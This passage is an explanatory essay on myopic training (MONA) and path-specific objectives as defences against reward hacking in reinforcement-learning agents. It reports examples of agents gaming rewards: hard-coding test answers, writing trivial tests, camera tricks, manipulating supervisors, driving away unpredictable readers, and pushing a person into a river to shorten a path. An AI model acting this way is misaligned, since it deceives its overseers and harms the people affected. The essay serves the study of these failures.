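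Letting the agent look a few steps ahead can compensate for poor approval. In the grid world, the agent needed a longer horizon to do well when approval was noisier, but the camera trick returned when the horizon was too long. A horizon of several steps also does not fully block the influence of later rewards, because rewards beyond it still affect what the agent learns to do in its next few steps, and those actions affect the return for the current one.

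A one-step horizon does not guarantee good behaviour either. The first step of a trick may happen to earn immediate reward, and the agent can then exploit the state it has reached. MONA also does not prevent tricks that fit within a single step, such as writing code that detects the tests and returns the expected answers.

In early 2025, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because developers could still detect and fix most reward hacking. The case for stronger remedies has since grown. In *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) reports that modern agents often cheat, sometimes after being told not to. But one of the report's main examples is hard-coding the answers to tests, which MONA would not prevent if the agent did it in one step.

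MONA also limits only the inner loop. A developer might train several models with it and keep the one with the highest total measured reward. In the programming experiment, that measure favoured the models that wrote trivial tests, so selecting on it would counteract MONA's effect.

### Can myopic training produce far-sighted agents?

Richard Ngo, whom Farquhar, Varma and colleagues cite as a critic of myopic optimisation, argued in 2020 that such training can lead to the same long-term planning as ordinary training. Let M(s, a) be the approval for action a in state s. An agent trained only on immediate approval should choose the action with the highest M. But an ordinary agent would choose the same action if it maximised its long-run return from the reward

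$$R(s,a,s')=M(s,a)-\gamma\max_{a'}M(s',a')$$

where s′ is the next state. With this reward, M is exactly the best discounted return the agent can get after taking action a. Every approval function therefore has a matching long-term objective. If predicting approval requires working out an action's distant effects, training may favour an agent that plans ahead in order to predict it.

Ngo also doubts that approval would prevent manipulation. Suppose a model writes a novel one paragraph at a time, and a supervisor judges each paragraph by predicting how the book will turn out. If the finished book would contain persuasive propaganda, a supervisor who predicts it in enough detail might be persuaded by it and approve the first paragraph. A supervisor who can't predict the book in that much detail might avoid the manipulation, but would struggle to judge the early steps of any complicated project,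 such as building a rocket.

Defenders of myopic training accept that it needn't produce short-sighted thinking, but reply that mistakes in approval do less damage than mistakes in reward. In a well-known case, an agent in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. A person judging each action would not have approved of this. An ordinary agent will go to great lengths to reach a state with a mistakenly high reward, whereas an agent trained on approval gets credit for each step towards it only if the overseer approves of that step.

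Ngo answers that a supervisor who notices bad behaviour could penalise it under ordinary training too. MONA's experiments support the defenders in cases where the supervisor doesn't notice, because shortening the horizon prevented tricks that the raters in the programming and loan settings missed. But those tasks had only two steps, so giving approval didn't take much foresight. The failure with the frozen copy supports Ngo's concern that approval accurate enough to train a capable agent may reintroduce the incentives that myopia was supposed to remove.

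Using short episodes to train a model for long-term results can keep per-episode myopia in the strict sense, as when a company rewards a model for forecast profits. But Carlsmith thinks such training makes the model more likely to have goals beyond the episode.

### The cost to exploration

The same credit rewards an agent for shaping the world and for exploring. If the return and the gradient both stop at the end of the first episode, an agent at the slot machine with a safe arm learns to pull that arm. In practice the loss can be large, as it was for the language models that Jiang and colleagues trained on single attempts at MineSweeper.

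MONA can restore some of this credit. An overseer who understands the slot machine could add 0.2, the average gain in the second episode, to the score for trying the unknown arm. This works only when the overseer can foresee the value of exploring. In its 2016 match against Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that top players first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues think such a move would be difficult, if not impossible, to learn with MONA.

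The MONA paper also proves that with perfect approval, MONA's policy is optimal. If approval instead measures how well an expert would do after the action, MONA's policy earns at least as much reward as the expert. It can earn more because it picks the best action at each step, assuming the expert takes over afterward, but it can't discover a long plan whose early steps look bad to the expert.

RL² avoids this drawback by resetting the environment while keeping the agent's memory and a long credit window. Context swapping might have a similar effect if every copy contained the same task. Developers can't fully reset real users or make identical copies of them.

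### Counting some effects and ignoring others

A designer could count only the later credit that arrives by acceptable routes, instead of cutting off all of it. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call a part of the environment delicate if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, as a person's political beliefs may be. Their path-specific objective counts every effect of an action on reward except those that pass through the delicate part.

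The designer estimates how the delicate part would have developed under some default behaviour, then computes the reward as if it had developed that way. The earlier maze explorer and the recommender that drives away unpredictable readers both have an ordinary return of +30 after giving up 20 points. If the audience counts as delicate and the default is to leave it unchanged, the recommender loses its later gain and its total is −20. The maze agent keeps its +30 because its gain came from what it learned.

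In a small demonstration, an agent must reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path earns 1 point. A short path earns 10, but a person blocks it, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. If the objective is calculated with the person's position held fixed on the path, pushing gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path, because it has no incentive to ignore what has already happened.

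For the news site, Farquhar, Carey and Everitt treated readers' interests as delicate and changed only how the outer loop scored the recommenders. They tried three ways of estimating what the interests would otherwise have been:

- simulating a recommender that chose articles at random;
- assuming that each reader's favourite topic became slightly more popular at every step;
- using the interests that readers had at the start.

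All three reduced the drift in interests by similar amounts, with no meaningful loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. The simulated recommender did slightly better than the other two. This is a more precise remedy than context swapping, but the researchers had a complete simulator in which they could replace readers' interests.

Outside a simulator, the site's designer would need to know what readers would have clicked on if their interests had developed differently while everything else stayed the same. No experiment can measure this directly for effects that unfold over several steps, so the designer needs a causal model and further assumptions. The designer also has to observe the delicate part well enough to model it, which is hard when that part consists of beliefs.

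Even a correct calculation removes only the incentive to change the delicate part. The result is safe only if that part also withstands side effects, a property Farquhar, Carey and Everitt call stability. For example, a recommender that accurately picks the articles that interest a reader most may cause harm if those articles also happen to radicalise the reader.

A related approach has the agent evaluate future states with a frozen copy of its present reward function, so it gains nothing by tampering with the function. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026) develop a practical method from the similar idea of current utility optimisation in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*. Existing defences usually keep an agent close to a known safe policy, which limits legitimate improvement as well as reward hacking, and their method is meant to avoid this.

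The designer must also decide which effects are unacceptable, and on the news site that was partly a moral choice. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt protected readers' interests but not their loyalty, because they considered it fine for a site to win readers through good service. Under their objective, the mix of readers therefore changed about as quickly as before. A recommender could still improve its score by losing the readers who were hardest to predict.
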